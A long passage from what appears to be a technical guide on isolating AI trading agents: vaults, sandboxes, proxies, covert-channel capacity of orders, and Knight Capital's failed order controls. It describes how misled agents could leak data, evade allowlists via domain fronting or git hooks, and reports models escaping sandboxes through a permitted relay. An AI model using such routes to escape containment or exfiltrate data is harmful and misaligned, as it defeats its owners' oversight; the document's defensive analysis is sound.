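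The token's safety depends on where those settings store it. Many ordinary git setups keep it in a plain text file that any program on the machine can read. Anthropic says its tokens are never reachable from the sandbox. Its June account fits that statement better, because it places GitHub tokens in the vault behind a proxy. In either case, generated code can upload whatever the token permits. If a trading firm keeps the order gate's rules in that repository, a misled agent could change them without stealing the token. The firm should keep the rules elsewhere or have a person review each change before it takes effect.

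The vault pattern protects credentials from theft by keeping them outside the sandbox. Pluto Security, a security company, tested the service from inside the sandbox in April 2026 and found that vault credentials never entered it and that the agent couldn't list them. The agent could still read environment variables (settings that programs receive when they start), attached files and its own instructions, including any keys a developer had put there.

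Pluto Security concluded that an attacker could still misuse the tools' existing permissions, so a trading agent would still need an order gate, for example in the MCP server that receives the call.

Anthropic later extended the vault to programs that expect a key in an environment variable. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, and a system outside replaces it with the real key as a request leaves. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* lists several limits that matter for trading:

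- The method fails for programs that use the secret to compute a signature, because they sign with the placeholder. Binance requires such signatures on orders, so the signing has to happen outside the sandbox.
- If a program exchanges the stored secret for a temporary token, that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.
- Unless the customer restricts it, the replacement applies to the body of a request as well as its headers. Generated code could write the placeholder into a message on a permitted website, and the real key would then appear in the message.

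Even where the method works, a narrow MCP tool with a gate behind it is safer for orders.

### The session log as an audit record

The log contains every model call, tool call and result. A compromised sandbox can't alter it, as Pluto Security notes, so an agent that makes a bad purchase can't change the record afterwards. The owner can look up which news item the agent read and what it did next. In the newest version of the service, customers can also export the log to their own monitoring tools (Pogorelec, 2026, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*).

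The protection doesn't stop the customer's own staff from deleting sessions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, customers can do so at any time. Pluto Security recommends archiving instead, which makes a session read-only and keeps its log, whereas deletion leaves no trail. A firm that must keep trading records should copy the events to storage that neither the agent nor the trading desk can erase.

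The log alone may not explain a trade, because the harness can trim or summarise events before passing them to Claude. A news item may be in the log but not have been in Claude's context when Claude proposed the order. The log also contains only what the agent learned about the order, so the parent still needs its own order record.

### Network settings and later versions

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* guide gave `unrestricted` as the default network setting, which allowed the sandbox to reach almost any host. In Pluto Security's April test, a new agent also had all eight built-in tools and could use them without approval. The guide's examples now use `limited`, which permits only listed hosts, and it advises `unrestricted` only for agents that must reach sites that can't be listed in advance.

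The revised guide no longer names a default. Anthropic's technical reference, *Create Environment*, lists the network setting as optional but doesn't specify which mode applies if it is omitted, so a trading firm should set it explicitly. If the mode is `limited` and no hosts are listed, the sandbox cannot reach any host. In Google's *Gemini Environments API*, the equivalent setting is simply called `disabled` and blocks all outbound traffic.

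Since April, Anthropic has also let customers run more of the service themselves. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) compares the three versions.

| Version | Generated code | Harness and log | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted sandboxes (May 2026) | Customer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents (November 2026) | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or another chosen provider |

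With self-hosted sandboxes, the customer runs a worker, a program that collects tool calls from a queue at Anthropic, runs them locally and sends back the results. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* says the worker needs only outbound web connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its network to incoming ones. The finance company Rogo is building an analyst agent on a related arrangement, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The agent's sandbox comes from the hosting company Vercel, whose firewall adds the credentials.

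The customer also takes over much of the security work. Under Anthropic's *Security model*, the customer is responsible for restricting outbound traffic and protecting the key that connects the worker to the queue. Someone who stole that key could submit false results to a session, such as an invented share price.

Even strict network settings on a self-hosted sandbox don't limit the agent's web search and page-fetching tools, because those run on Anthropic's servers. An agent whose sandbox has no internet connection could still leak account data by requesting a page from an attacker's site with the data in the address. The firm can switch these tools off or, since August, restrict them to chosen domains.

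### Three places for the loop and the model

An agent whose sandbox has no network access can still use a hosted model, because the program that calls the model can run outside the sandbox. A firm can run the agent loop outside the sandbox, run the loop inside and relay its model calls, or run both the loop and the model inside.

Anthropic's design runs the agent loop in a harness outside the sandbox and seals code execution inside it. The harness has an ordinary connection to the model, and the sandbox only receives commands and returns text. The firm must trust the harness as it trusts the parent, because the harness is online and handles everything the agent reads. If the model provider runs the harness, the provider also stores the session history, including positions and planned trades. The XMPL agent would not need a sandbox under this arrangement because it only reads snapshots and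 proposes orders, but an agent that writes programs to test strategies would.

OpenAI's tools for building agents separate the agent loop from the sandbox in nearly the same way. What OpenAI calls the harness handles the loop, model calls, choice of tools, approvals and recovery. What it calls compute is the sandbox, where the model directs file edits and commands. OpenAI accepts narrow credentials inside the sandbox, while Anthropic argues against relying on them in its April post. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sandbox security* that generated code can read the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service, but that key permits nothing else. OpenAI advises keeping credentials for other services outside the sandbox, where a proxy can add them to approved requests.

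With OpenAI's tools, a firm also has to choose where MCP connections start. If they start in the firm's own environment, that environment needs outbound access to the MCP server. If they start at OpenAI, OpenAI has to be able to reach the server, which is awkward when the server is the firm's order gate. Anthropic offers a tunnel that the firm opens from its own side, so the gate needs no public address. The tunnel is still a research preview.

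The whole agent, including its loop, can run inside the sandbox while the parent forwards its requests to the model. In OpenShell, sandbox software from NVIDIA, the agent's program sends its requests to a local address, and a gateway adds the real key for the model. This also confines the harness, which helps if the harness has a bug or includes a malicious package.

The relay needs strict rules because generated code can use it too. It should accept only one destination and replace any key that the sandbox supplies. Otherwise, the code could use an attacker's account at the same provider and leave the firm's data there. The relay should also remove options that make the provider's servers fetch web pages, and it should cap spending. Managed Agents has had a spending cap since August, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. This cap limits the cost of the model, not the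 size of trades. A session pauses when it reaches the cap, so a trading agent with open positions would lose access to its model while still holding them.

Running the loop inside the sandbox also brings back the faults of Anthropic's first version. Generated code can interfere with the harness, and a crash can end the run. OpenAI considers the arrangement convenient for prototypes but warns that it puts control of the agent and the code it runs inside the same boundary. A firm that chooses this arrangement should have the parent keep the log.

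A firm can also keep the model inside its own systems by running an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to use. No prompts leave the firm, no provider can change or withdraw the model, and the firm can rerun an old decision on exactly the same version. But the firm has to buy or rent the hardware and keep it running. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone. The firm also gives up the models that Anthropic and OpenAI offer only as hosted services.

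The main reason to accept those drawbacks is confidentiality. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced the version in which customers run everything except the model. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) points out that every prompt and tool result still goes to the model's provider. An agreement not to retain the data may help, but not with every model. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, requires 30 days' retention unless Anthropic authorises an exception.

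Vonk also found that if a safety filter blocks a request sent to Anthropic, a different and possibly weaker Claude model may answer it by default, with no notice except in the session history. A firm that has tested its strategy on one model should turn this fallback off.

The owner of the $100,000 account has little reason to care if a provider can see a plan to buy 199 shares of a large company, so a hosted model with the agent loop outside the sandbox is the easier choice. A fund whose planned purchases could move the price has a much stronger reason to run its own model.

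## Docker Sandboxes and Claude Code: how network access is removed and what can still pass

Anthropic runs the sandboxes for its standard Managed Agents service, but an owner who runs an agent on their own machine has to choose and configure a sandbox. The documentation for two coding-agent products explains the main options. Anthropic's guide to securely deploying Claude Code, its agent for writing software, covers several ways to isolate the agent. Docker Sandboxes, from the company behind the Docker container software, runs Claude Code and similar agents in small virtual machines. Neither product is meant for trading, but a trading agent's sandbox can use the same mechanisms.

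### A container with no network and one local socket

A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. A container is a group of programs with its own view of the files, running programs and network, but it still uses the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on.

Docker's `--network none` setting cuts a container off from every outside network. According to Anthropic, direct connections and DNS lookups then fail. Anthropic's example configuration also removes the privileges a program would need to change the network settings from inside the container.

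The container still needs a way to reach the parent, so the owner can mount a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine that appears as a file. In Anthropic's example, a proxy listens at the other end. In the XMPL design, the parent would listen instead and accept only its named tool calls, plus model requests if the harness runs inside the container.

The example also limits the container to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. A trading agent needs such limits if the parent runs on the same machine, because a runaway program could otherwise slow the order gate or the exit rules.

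The container shares the kernel, the socket and any mounted folders with the host. Mounting a folder as read-only prevents changes, but the agent can still read any keys in it. Anthropic warns about `.env` files, which often hold passwords and keys, so the owner should mount a folder that contains only the snapshot. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that mounting the socket that controls Docker itself would give the agent full access to the owner's environment. The agent could then start a second container with an internet connection.

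### Filtering system calls

Because a container shares the host's kernel, a kernel bug can let a program escape from it. A system-call filter reduces this risk by refusing calls the agent doesn't need, but it can't protect against a bug in a call it allows. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) found that a current version still allows 361 unconditionally. An agent that only reads a snapshot and writes to one socket needs far fewer, so its owner can use a much stricter filter.

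Claude Code can also apply operating-system restrictions without a container. Anthropic's sandbox runtime uses bubblewrap on Linux and Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. It limits which files a program can read or change, and sends network traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to configured domains. This is the easiest option to set up, but it also relies on the host's kernel.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes giving agents fake secrets and instructions to escape from four sandboxes, with approval prompts switched off. None of the four blocked all six kinds of attack. Claude Code's built-in sandbox on macOS did well at blocking writes, but the agent could read the `.env` file and send its contents to an outside server. This differs from how Anthropic describes its proxy, perhaps because of how TNG configured the sandbox. TNG's own container sandbox kept the network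 and host files locked down, although the agent deleted everything inside the container. Two of the four products were TNG's, so the test is weak evidence for a ranking. Before connecting an account, an owner can check the sandbox's settings by trying to reach a forbidden website and read a dummy key from inside it.

### gVisor and small virtual machines

gVisor, a Google project, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so an attacker would first have to find a bug in gVisor and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. The owner has to trust gVisor's code, and some programs run much more slowly. According to Anthropic, pure calculation loses almost no speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times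 slower. An agent that tests strategies on thousands of small price files would suffer badly. Combining the prices into one large file would avoid most of the delay.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) separates from the host with the help of the processor. A bug in that kernel therefore doesn't directly expose the host, but the owner has to trust the hypervisor and the code that imitates devices such as disks. Firecracker, software for very small virtual machines, starts one in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, according to Anthropic. It can run without a network interface and communicate with a proxy on the host through a virtual socket, which does the same job as the container's Unix socket.

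Docker Sandboxes also gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can install software and act as administrator inside the virtual machine because Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain the agent. The network isn't fully sealed, though. Outgoing web connections pass through a proxy on the host, which blocks any destination its policy doesn't allow.

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) give approximate start-up times for these mechanisms. They developed a competing tool, so their comparison may favour light sandboxes. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that each of its containers used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak.

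| Mechanism | Shared with the host | Must be trusted | Start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Kernel, permitted files | Host kernel | About 30 ms | Very low |
| Container | Kernel, mounted folders, socket | Host kernel and container software | About 300 ms | 50 to 200 MB of memory |
| gVisor | Mounted folders, socket, limited use of the kernel | gVisor, then the host kernel | About 200 ms | Little for calculation, high for many small files |
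| Firecracker | Hardware, virtual socket | Hypervisor and device code | About 100 ms | Under 5 MiB of extra memory |

In every row, the owner also has to trust the program at the other end of the socket.

These start-up times hardly matter to an agent that starts once each morning, but they matter more if the harness creates a new sandbox for every tool call. *SpecBox* (2026) estimates that doing so can add a delay on the order of seconds, and proposes predicting which sandbox the agent will need and starting it while the model is still generating text.

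For most agents, the model takes more time than the sandbox. In *Airlock* (2026), model calls took more than 70% of an agent's total time under both sandbox designs tested. Adding a ledger of the agent's activity lengthened the average task from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. Wang and Zheng timed mediation more directly and found that a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when a supervisor outside the sandbox checked each network message. The XMPL agent reasons for 25 seconds, so its owner can choose the stronger isolation without noticing the delay.

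### How the mechanisms compare in independent tests

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran five sandbox products on the same server. Three used small virtual machines, one was gVisor and one used ordinary containers. They didn't test Docker Sandboxes or Claude Code, and they chose not to rank the products overall.

In 28 checks for information about the host, the virtual machines leaked at most one item each, gVisor two and the container ten, including the serial numbers of the server's disks. Under a heavy workload, the programs enforcing the isolation used 8 to 25 different system calls on the host for the virtual machines, 41 for gVisor and 62 for the container. Using fewer different calls gives an attacker fewer ways to reach a kernel bug. However, the container product ran its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's default filter, so a container configured as Anthropic suggests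 should be harder to escape from.

A virtual machine wasn't better on every measure. The researchers also counted how many of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks a program in each sandbox could reach. gVisor exposed 5, the container 11 and the virtual machines between 7 and 12. Reaching a feature doesn't mean an attack will work. The wide range among the virtual machines shows how much the number of exposed features depends on configuration.

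The speed of updates varied even more. Developers of the underlying isolation software generally had a fix ready when they announced a flaw, but some products went more than a year without adopting a newer version. An owner should therefore check which version a product contains. A trading agent's sandbox may run for months without an update because nobody wants to interrupt a working strategy.

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, compared sandboxes for coding agents on features that make them easier to use, not on resistance to attack. Docker Sandboxes and Prasakis's own SideKernel each passed 19 of 23 tests, and three other products passed 12. Only Docker Sandboxes passed all five networking tests. It lists the domains a sandbox has contacted and lets the user change the allowlist while the sandbox runs.

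### What Docker Sandboxes still shares

By default, Docker's `sbx run` command gives the sandboxed agent write access to the current folder on the host. Docker warns that this folder may contain files that run automatically later, such as git hooks, which are programs that git runs when the user saves or uploads code. Edits to hooks don't appear in the usual list of changes. A misled trading agent could edit a hook, and the next time the owner saved the code, the hook would run outside the sandbox, where it might be able to read the broker's key.

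In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a private copy and can't change the original folder. It can still read every file in that folder, including a `.env` file. A sandbox without a shared folder prevents the agent from reading or changing the original files, and a trading agent that receives its snapshot through a tool call doesn't need a shared folder.

Several other connections remain:

- **SSH signing.** If the owner has SSH set up to hold login keys in memory, the sandbox can by default request signatures from those keys without reading them. If the owner uses the same key to log in to the parent's machine, and the network policy allows that destination, a misled agent could log in there too.
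- **The clipboard.** Programs in the sandbox can write text to the owner's clipboard, though they can't read text already there. The owner might then paste a planted command into a terminal.
- **Shared skills.** A folder of instructions and scripts can be common to several sandboxes, so one agent may be able to change what another later reads. Docker's documentation gives both read-only and read-write as the default, so the owner should set this explicitly.
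- **Local MCP servers.** These run on the host, outside the virtual machine, with the host's permissions.

A local MCP server is also the natural place to attach the parent. The agent would call it through Docker's gateway while the key stayed on the host. Docker tells users to treat such servers as trusted, and the owner has to trust the parent anyway. The owner should remove the gateway's other servers and any default domains the agent doesn't need. The defaults include `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services, among them storage that anyone can rent.

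### A proxy that inserts keys and a parent that offers operations

Most web traffic is encrypted between the sender and the destination, so an ordinary proxy can pass a request along but can't read it or add a key to it. The owner therefore installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real destination. The proxy decrypts the request, adds the key, encrypts the request again and sends it on. This lets the proxy read everything the agent exchanges with that service, so the owner has to trust it with that data.

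A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic is simpler, but its allowlist is easier to evade. By default, Anthropic's sandbox runtime checks only the site name that the program supplies. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy the name of an approved site, but its encrypted request names a different site at the same hosting company. Wang and Zheng point out that approving a network address has a similar weakness, since an attacker's service may share an address with a legitimate one. They recommend rules that also cover the type of request and the path, the part of a web address after the site's name.

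The table shows what happens if a misled agent sends five kinds of request to a broker. The key in this example permits everything the owner could do.

| Request | Proxy that adds the key | Proxy that also checks type and path | Parent with an order gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Withdraw cash | Succeeds | Fails if the path isn't listed | No such operation |
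| Use a function the broker added last week | Succeeds | Fails if the path isn't listed | No such operation |
| Buy 2,000 shares instead of 20 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Buy 20 shares because of a false story | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A developer could extend the proxy to check quantities too, but that would take most of the work of writing a parent. A parent can also return only the order's status from the broker's reply, which might include the account number and the owner's name.

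For services other than the model, Anthropic describes both traffic forwarding and custom tools, and notes that custom tools don't require decrypting traffic. Forwarding may be the only practical choice for a coding agent that uses hundreds of websites, but a trading agent that needs one broker and a few data sources has much less reason to use it.

Neither design is safe if an attacker can take over the program that relays the requests. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models in an internal evaluation had reached the internet through the one relay their sandbox permitted. A parent with a few short operations gives an attacker less code to exploit than a general web proxy does.

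### Nitro Enclaves reverse the trust

A Nitro Enclave from Amazon Web Services (AWS) looks similar but protects against a different threat. It is an isolated virtual machine that a customer splits off from a rented server. It has its own memory and processors but no network, no permanent storage and no way for anyone to log in. One local channel connects it to the server.

A sealed trading agent confines the suspect program and keeps the key outside. An AWS Nitro Enclave does the reverse, holding the trusted program and its secret inside. It treats the server outside, which AWS calls the "parent instance", as a possible attacker, and even that server's administrator can't read the enclave's memory.

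The enclave can also prove which software it is running. AWS's virtualisation system signs a statement containing hashes of that software, and the customer's key service can be set to release a key only if the hashes match, so that an altered program can't get the key.

A trading firm could combine the two designs by putting the order gate and the broker's key in an enclave and the agent in an ordinary sandbox. The server between them would relay encrypted messages to the broker. An attacker who controlled the server could delay or block orders but couldn't read the key or change an order inside the encrypted connection.

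The gate would still need trustworthy data. If the server supplied the prices, an attacker there could make an oversized order appear to fit within the cap, so the enclave would have to fetch prices through its own encrypted connection to the vendor. Because the enclave has no permanent storage, it would depend on the server for its order log after a restart, and an attacker could supply an old copy. The enclave would therefore have to compare the log with the broker's records before accepting orders. An enclave mainly helps a firm that worries about its own administrators or a compromised server.

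### How much information an order can carry

A sealed agent can still send information out through the calls the parent permits, as in Lampson's example of the bill. The number of possible messages sets an upper limit on how much one call can carry:

bits per call = log₂(number of different calls the agent can make)

If an order names one of 500 ticker symbols, one of two sides (buy or sell) and one of 100 sizes, there are 500 × 2 × 100 = 100,000 possible orders, so each order can carry up to log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A 200-character search query that draws on 64 possible characters can carry log₂(64) = 6 bits per character, or up to 1,200 bits in total, as much as 72 orders.

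An attacker who wants a list of the owner's 20 holdings must extract about 312 bits, since each holding takes about 15.6 bits to specify one of 500 symbols and one of 100 position sizes. The list would fit easily into one search query, but sending it through orders would take 19 of them.

The parent would struggle to spot the list in a query because the agent can disguise it. Ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000 carry about 100 bits and can look like an ordinary search. Blocking queries that contain account numbers or ticker symbols wouldn't prevent this.

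These figures are upper limits, and the attacker also has to be able to read the message. A search query goes to the search company, which isn't necessarily the attacker. An order goes to the broker, and an outsider watching the market sees only anonymous trades among thousands of others. A tool that can fetch any web page is more dangerous, because the attacker can own the site that receives the request.

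The earlier XMPL design allows more than 16.6 bits per order. Its gate doesn't check how far the limit price is from the market price, so the agent could offer to buy XMPL at any price from one cent to $50.10. The choice of price alone carries about 12.3 bits. Most of those orders would never fill, so the agent could use them to send messages for free and then cancel them. Some exchanges sell data feeds that show waiting orders.

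If the limit price had to be within 0.5% of the current price, the agent could choose from about 51 prices, or 5.7 bits. The parent could also set the limit price itself, which would remove this channel. Orders that the agent later cancels should count towards its daily allowance.

The second at which the parent sends an order can also convey up to 14.5 bits, because a trading day has 23,400 seconds. Releasing orders only at 13 fixed times, one every half hour, would reduce this to 3.7 bits. Orders would then wait 15 minutes on average, and XMPL's price would typically move 0.37% in that time, by the earlier formula. For a small owner, that is a large price movement to risk for blocking a channel that few people could read.

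Rate limits work on every channel. The next table leaves out timing and assumes that the parent fixes the limit price.

| What the agent can send | Bits per call | Calls per day | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the parent chooses all the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An order | 16.6 | 10 | About 166 |
| A news request naming one of 500 symbols | 9.0 | 100 | About 900 |
| A free search query of 200 characters | 1,200 | 100 | 120,000 |

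At ten orders a day, the agent could send about 21 bytes, roughly a short sentence. With no rate limit and one order per second, it could send nearly 49,000 bytes. The free searches could carry 15,000 bytes a day, enough for several pages of the owner's plans.

A low-capacity channel can still do significant harm. A rival who wants to know only whether a fund will sell tomorrow needs a single bit, so a fund with such secrets may have to accept the delay of fixed release times. For the owner of the $100,000 account, removing free-text searches and arbitrary web pages matters much more than rounding order sizes.

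### What a network ban costs in research

A network ban that protects the owner's data can also lead to worse decisions, because an agent that receives only a fixed snapshot can't follow up on what it reads. If it reads that a pump maker has won a city contract, it can't look for the contract on the city's website, read the local paper or check whether a competitor has challenged the award. It may miss a good trade or act on a story that a quick search would have disproved.

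Blocking a sandbox's network access may also lead people to remove the protection. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sandbox without network access as an example of a blanket restriction that users "are sure to disable quickly" to get their work done. The researchers expect this but didn't measure how often it happens.

Prasakis's survey offers some indirect support. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 used a sandbox and seven had stopped. Eight of those 33 reported trouble with networking, which tied for the most common complaint. The survey was informal and drew mainly on Prasakis's professional and university contacts, and it doesn't show that networking trouble made anyone stop using a sandbox. Among people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered using one.

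Coding agents download packages and documentation as they work, so a network ban interrupts them many times a day. A trading agent's needs are easier to predict, and its owner can restore much of its ability to do research without opening the network.

The parent can download a large archive of company filings and news and let the agent search it locally. The agent can then write any query because its queries never leave the machine. The archive needs storage and perhaps a licence, and it will lack recent or obscure pages. Those gaps may be acceptable for an owner who holds shares for weeks.

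The agent could instead send requests with fixed fields, choosing a company and one of five kinds of document, and the parent would fetch the document from a source it had selected in advance. With 500 companies, each request would carry at most 11.3 bits. The agent would get recent filings, but it still couldn't check the city's website unless the owner had added it.

For open-ended research, the owner can use two agents, following the separation that Wang and Zheng recommend. A research agent searches the web but never receives the account's positions or plans, so it can't leak them. It passes its report to the trading agent, which has that information but no web access. The research agent's questions should come from the owner or a fixed schedule, because questions written by the trading agent could reveal the account's positions. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that the separation doesn't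 control what the report contains.

The trading agent can also keep a local list of the information it lacked. The owner can read the list at the end of the day and add useful sources to the next snapshot, which may make it less tempting to turn the network back on.

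## Knight Capital and the US market access rule: checks outside the trading program

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but the order gate has to stop orders that are too large. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and the rule has required US brokers to run such a gate since July 2011. Just over a year after it took effect, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on orders it sent in about 45 minutes, although it had checks on its orders and people watching its positions.

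### What brokers have to check

The rule applies to brokers and dealers with market access. Nasdaq's copy of the rule, *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, defines market access mainly as the ability to trade as a member or subscriber on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers and sellers). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) includes brokers that let customers trade directly on these venues. The rule ended naked access, in which some brokers let customers' orders go unchecked to an exchange under the broker's identifier.

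An AI agent's order has to pass the same checks as one that a person types. The firm with market access must run these checks. That may not be the customer's own broker, because many retail brokers pass orders to another firm, as Knight's broker customers did.

Before an order goes out, the controls must block it if it would exceed a credit or capital threshold the broker has set in advance. These thresholds apply to the total for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also block orders that look like duplicates and orders with a clearly wrong price or size, whether judged one at a time or over a short period. Other checks block orders that would break trading regulations, such as a purchase by someone barred from trading that security.

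The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks but sets no numerical thresholds, so each broker chooses its own. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't set the thresholds or switch the controls off. The broker may use another company's software, but it must understand how the software works and set the limits itself. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, criticises firms that let a trading venue set financial thresholds without their involvement.

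According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff described one narrow exception, under which a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a client by contract only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. The exception doesn't cover the credit, capital and erroneous-order checks.

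### How Knight's router ran out of control

The SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account of the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The firm accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. To fill a customer's order, its router, SMARS, sent one or more smaller orders to trading venues.

SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was full.

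In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. Technicians installed the code in stages from July 27, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

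When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they were filled but didn't pass this to SMARS.

SMARS sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 small customer orders. These produced over 4 million executions, nearly 1,500 a second, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

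Knight paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Controls that didn't stop the orders

Knight checked orders for errors in several systems before they reached its router, SMARS. It had too few checks on the orders SMARS sent out, and it didn't compare them with the orders coming in. A price limit set at 9.5% from the best price in the market didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

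The executions that Knight couldn't match to customers' orders went into a holding account with a $2 million limit. No program blocked orders when the account exceeded that limit. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in total, more than 3,000 times the limit.

At the start of trading, senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitor called PMON. But PMON only tracked trades after they had happened and couldn't stop new orders. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when volumes were high, which made its reports inaccurate during the failure.

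Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight could have used these messages to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, but it hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight had already had a similar problem in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. In its compliance reviews, Knight mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

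### Blocks and totals in the parent

Like the parent in a sealed design, SMARS was the trusted program that sent orders to the market. A perfect sandbox around whatever chose the trades would therefore not have prevented Knight's loss. The owner of an agent needs to limit the parent's mistakes as well.

One remedy is a small, separate program at the last point before the broker that counts the shares sent under each approved proposal. In the earlier example, the owner approved 199 shares of XMPL. If a fault made the parent send that order repeatedly, its gate might not catch the repeats because it had already finished its check. The counter would block everything after the first 199 shares. It would need to keep its own record, because if it relied on the faulty program's figures, it could fail too.

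The counter has to refuse the orders itself. If it only sent the owner a message, it would have the same weakness as PMON. FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which keep an order from reaching the market, from soft blocks, which hold it until a person decides. It recommends that staff record why they released a soft-blocked order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. The XMPL owner's approval of orders above $5,000 is a soft block, while the 10% cap on each company is a hard block.

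The parent could also block the start of the day's trading while its log contains an unexplained error. This would delay trading over some harmless errors, but at Knight the e-mails would have been a reason to stay out of the market.

Limits on each order are not enough either, because many acceptable orders can add up to an unacceptable position. FINRA found that some brokers still rely on separate controls without considering their combined effect. The XMPL gate counts existing shares and unfilled purchases, which is better than the position limits at Knight that ignored outstanding orders. But it only limits how much the agent holds in each company. The agent could buy 199 shares, sell them and repeat this 20 times in a day without exceeding the cap, trading almost $400,000 of shares in a $100,000 account. If each trade cost 0.1%, the owner would lose about $400 that day, even if the price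 never moved. A daily cap on purchases would prevent this.

The table compares the rule's main duties with the XMPL design.

| Duty under the rule | Equivalent in the parent | Present in the XMPL design? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and capital thresholds for the total | A cap on the whole account's positions and daily purchases | Partly: the cap covers each company separately |
| Limits on the price and size of orders | A maximum size and a limit price close to the market | Partly: the gate doesn't reject very low bids |
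| Protection against duplicate orders | Fixed identifiers and a check for unresolved orders | Yes, but without a separate counter |
| A ban on restricted securities | An allowlist | Yes |
| Access only for authorised people and accounts | A key that only the parent holds | Yes |
| Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | A report to the owner after each fill | Partly: the parent records each fill and alerts the owner if records differ |
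| Direct and exclusive control of the limits | Limits that the agent can read but not change | Yes |
| Annual review and certification | Tests of every rule, repeated after each change | No fixed schedule |

The review is especially important because Knight's disaster began with a software update. An owner who updates the parent should check that every copy is running the new version and delete code that is no longer in use. FINRA recommends approving and documenting temporary changes to limits, then restoring the original values. A parent can restore the old cap automatically at the end of the day, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

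### The ability to halt without finding the fault

Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which let incoming orders activate Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so an early halt would have saved a great deal of money even if it had also interrupted good orders.

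One lesson in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, is that a broker should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one trading group, but nothing comparable for SMARS.

Suitable triggers for the XMPL parent to stop buying are ordering more shares than the owner approved, sending more than a set number of orders a minute, or holding a position that differs from the broker's record. Each can be detected without knowing the cause. The parent should then also cancel unfilled purchases, but leave the broker's protective stops in place. A person should have to restart trading.

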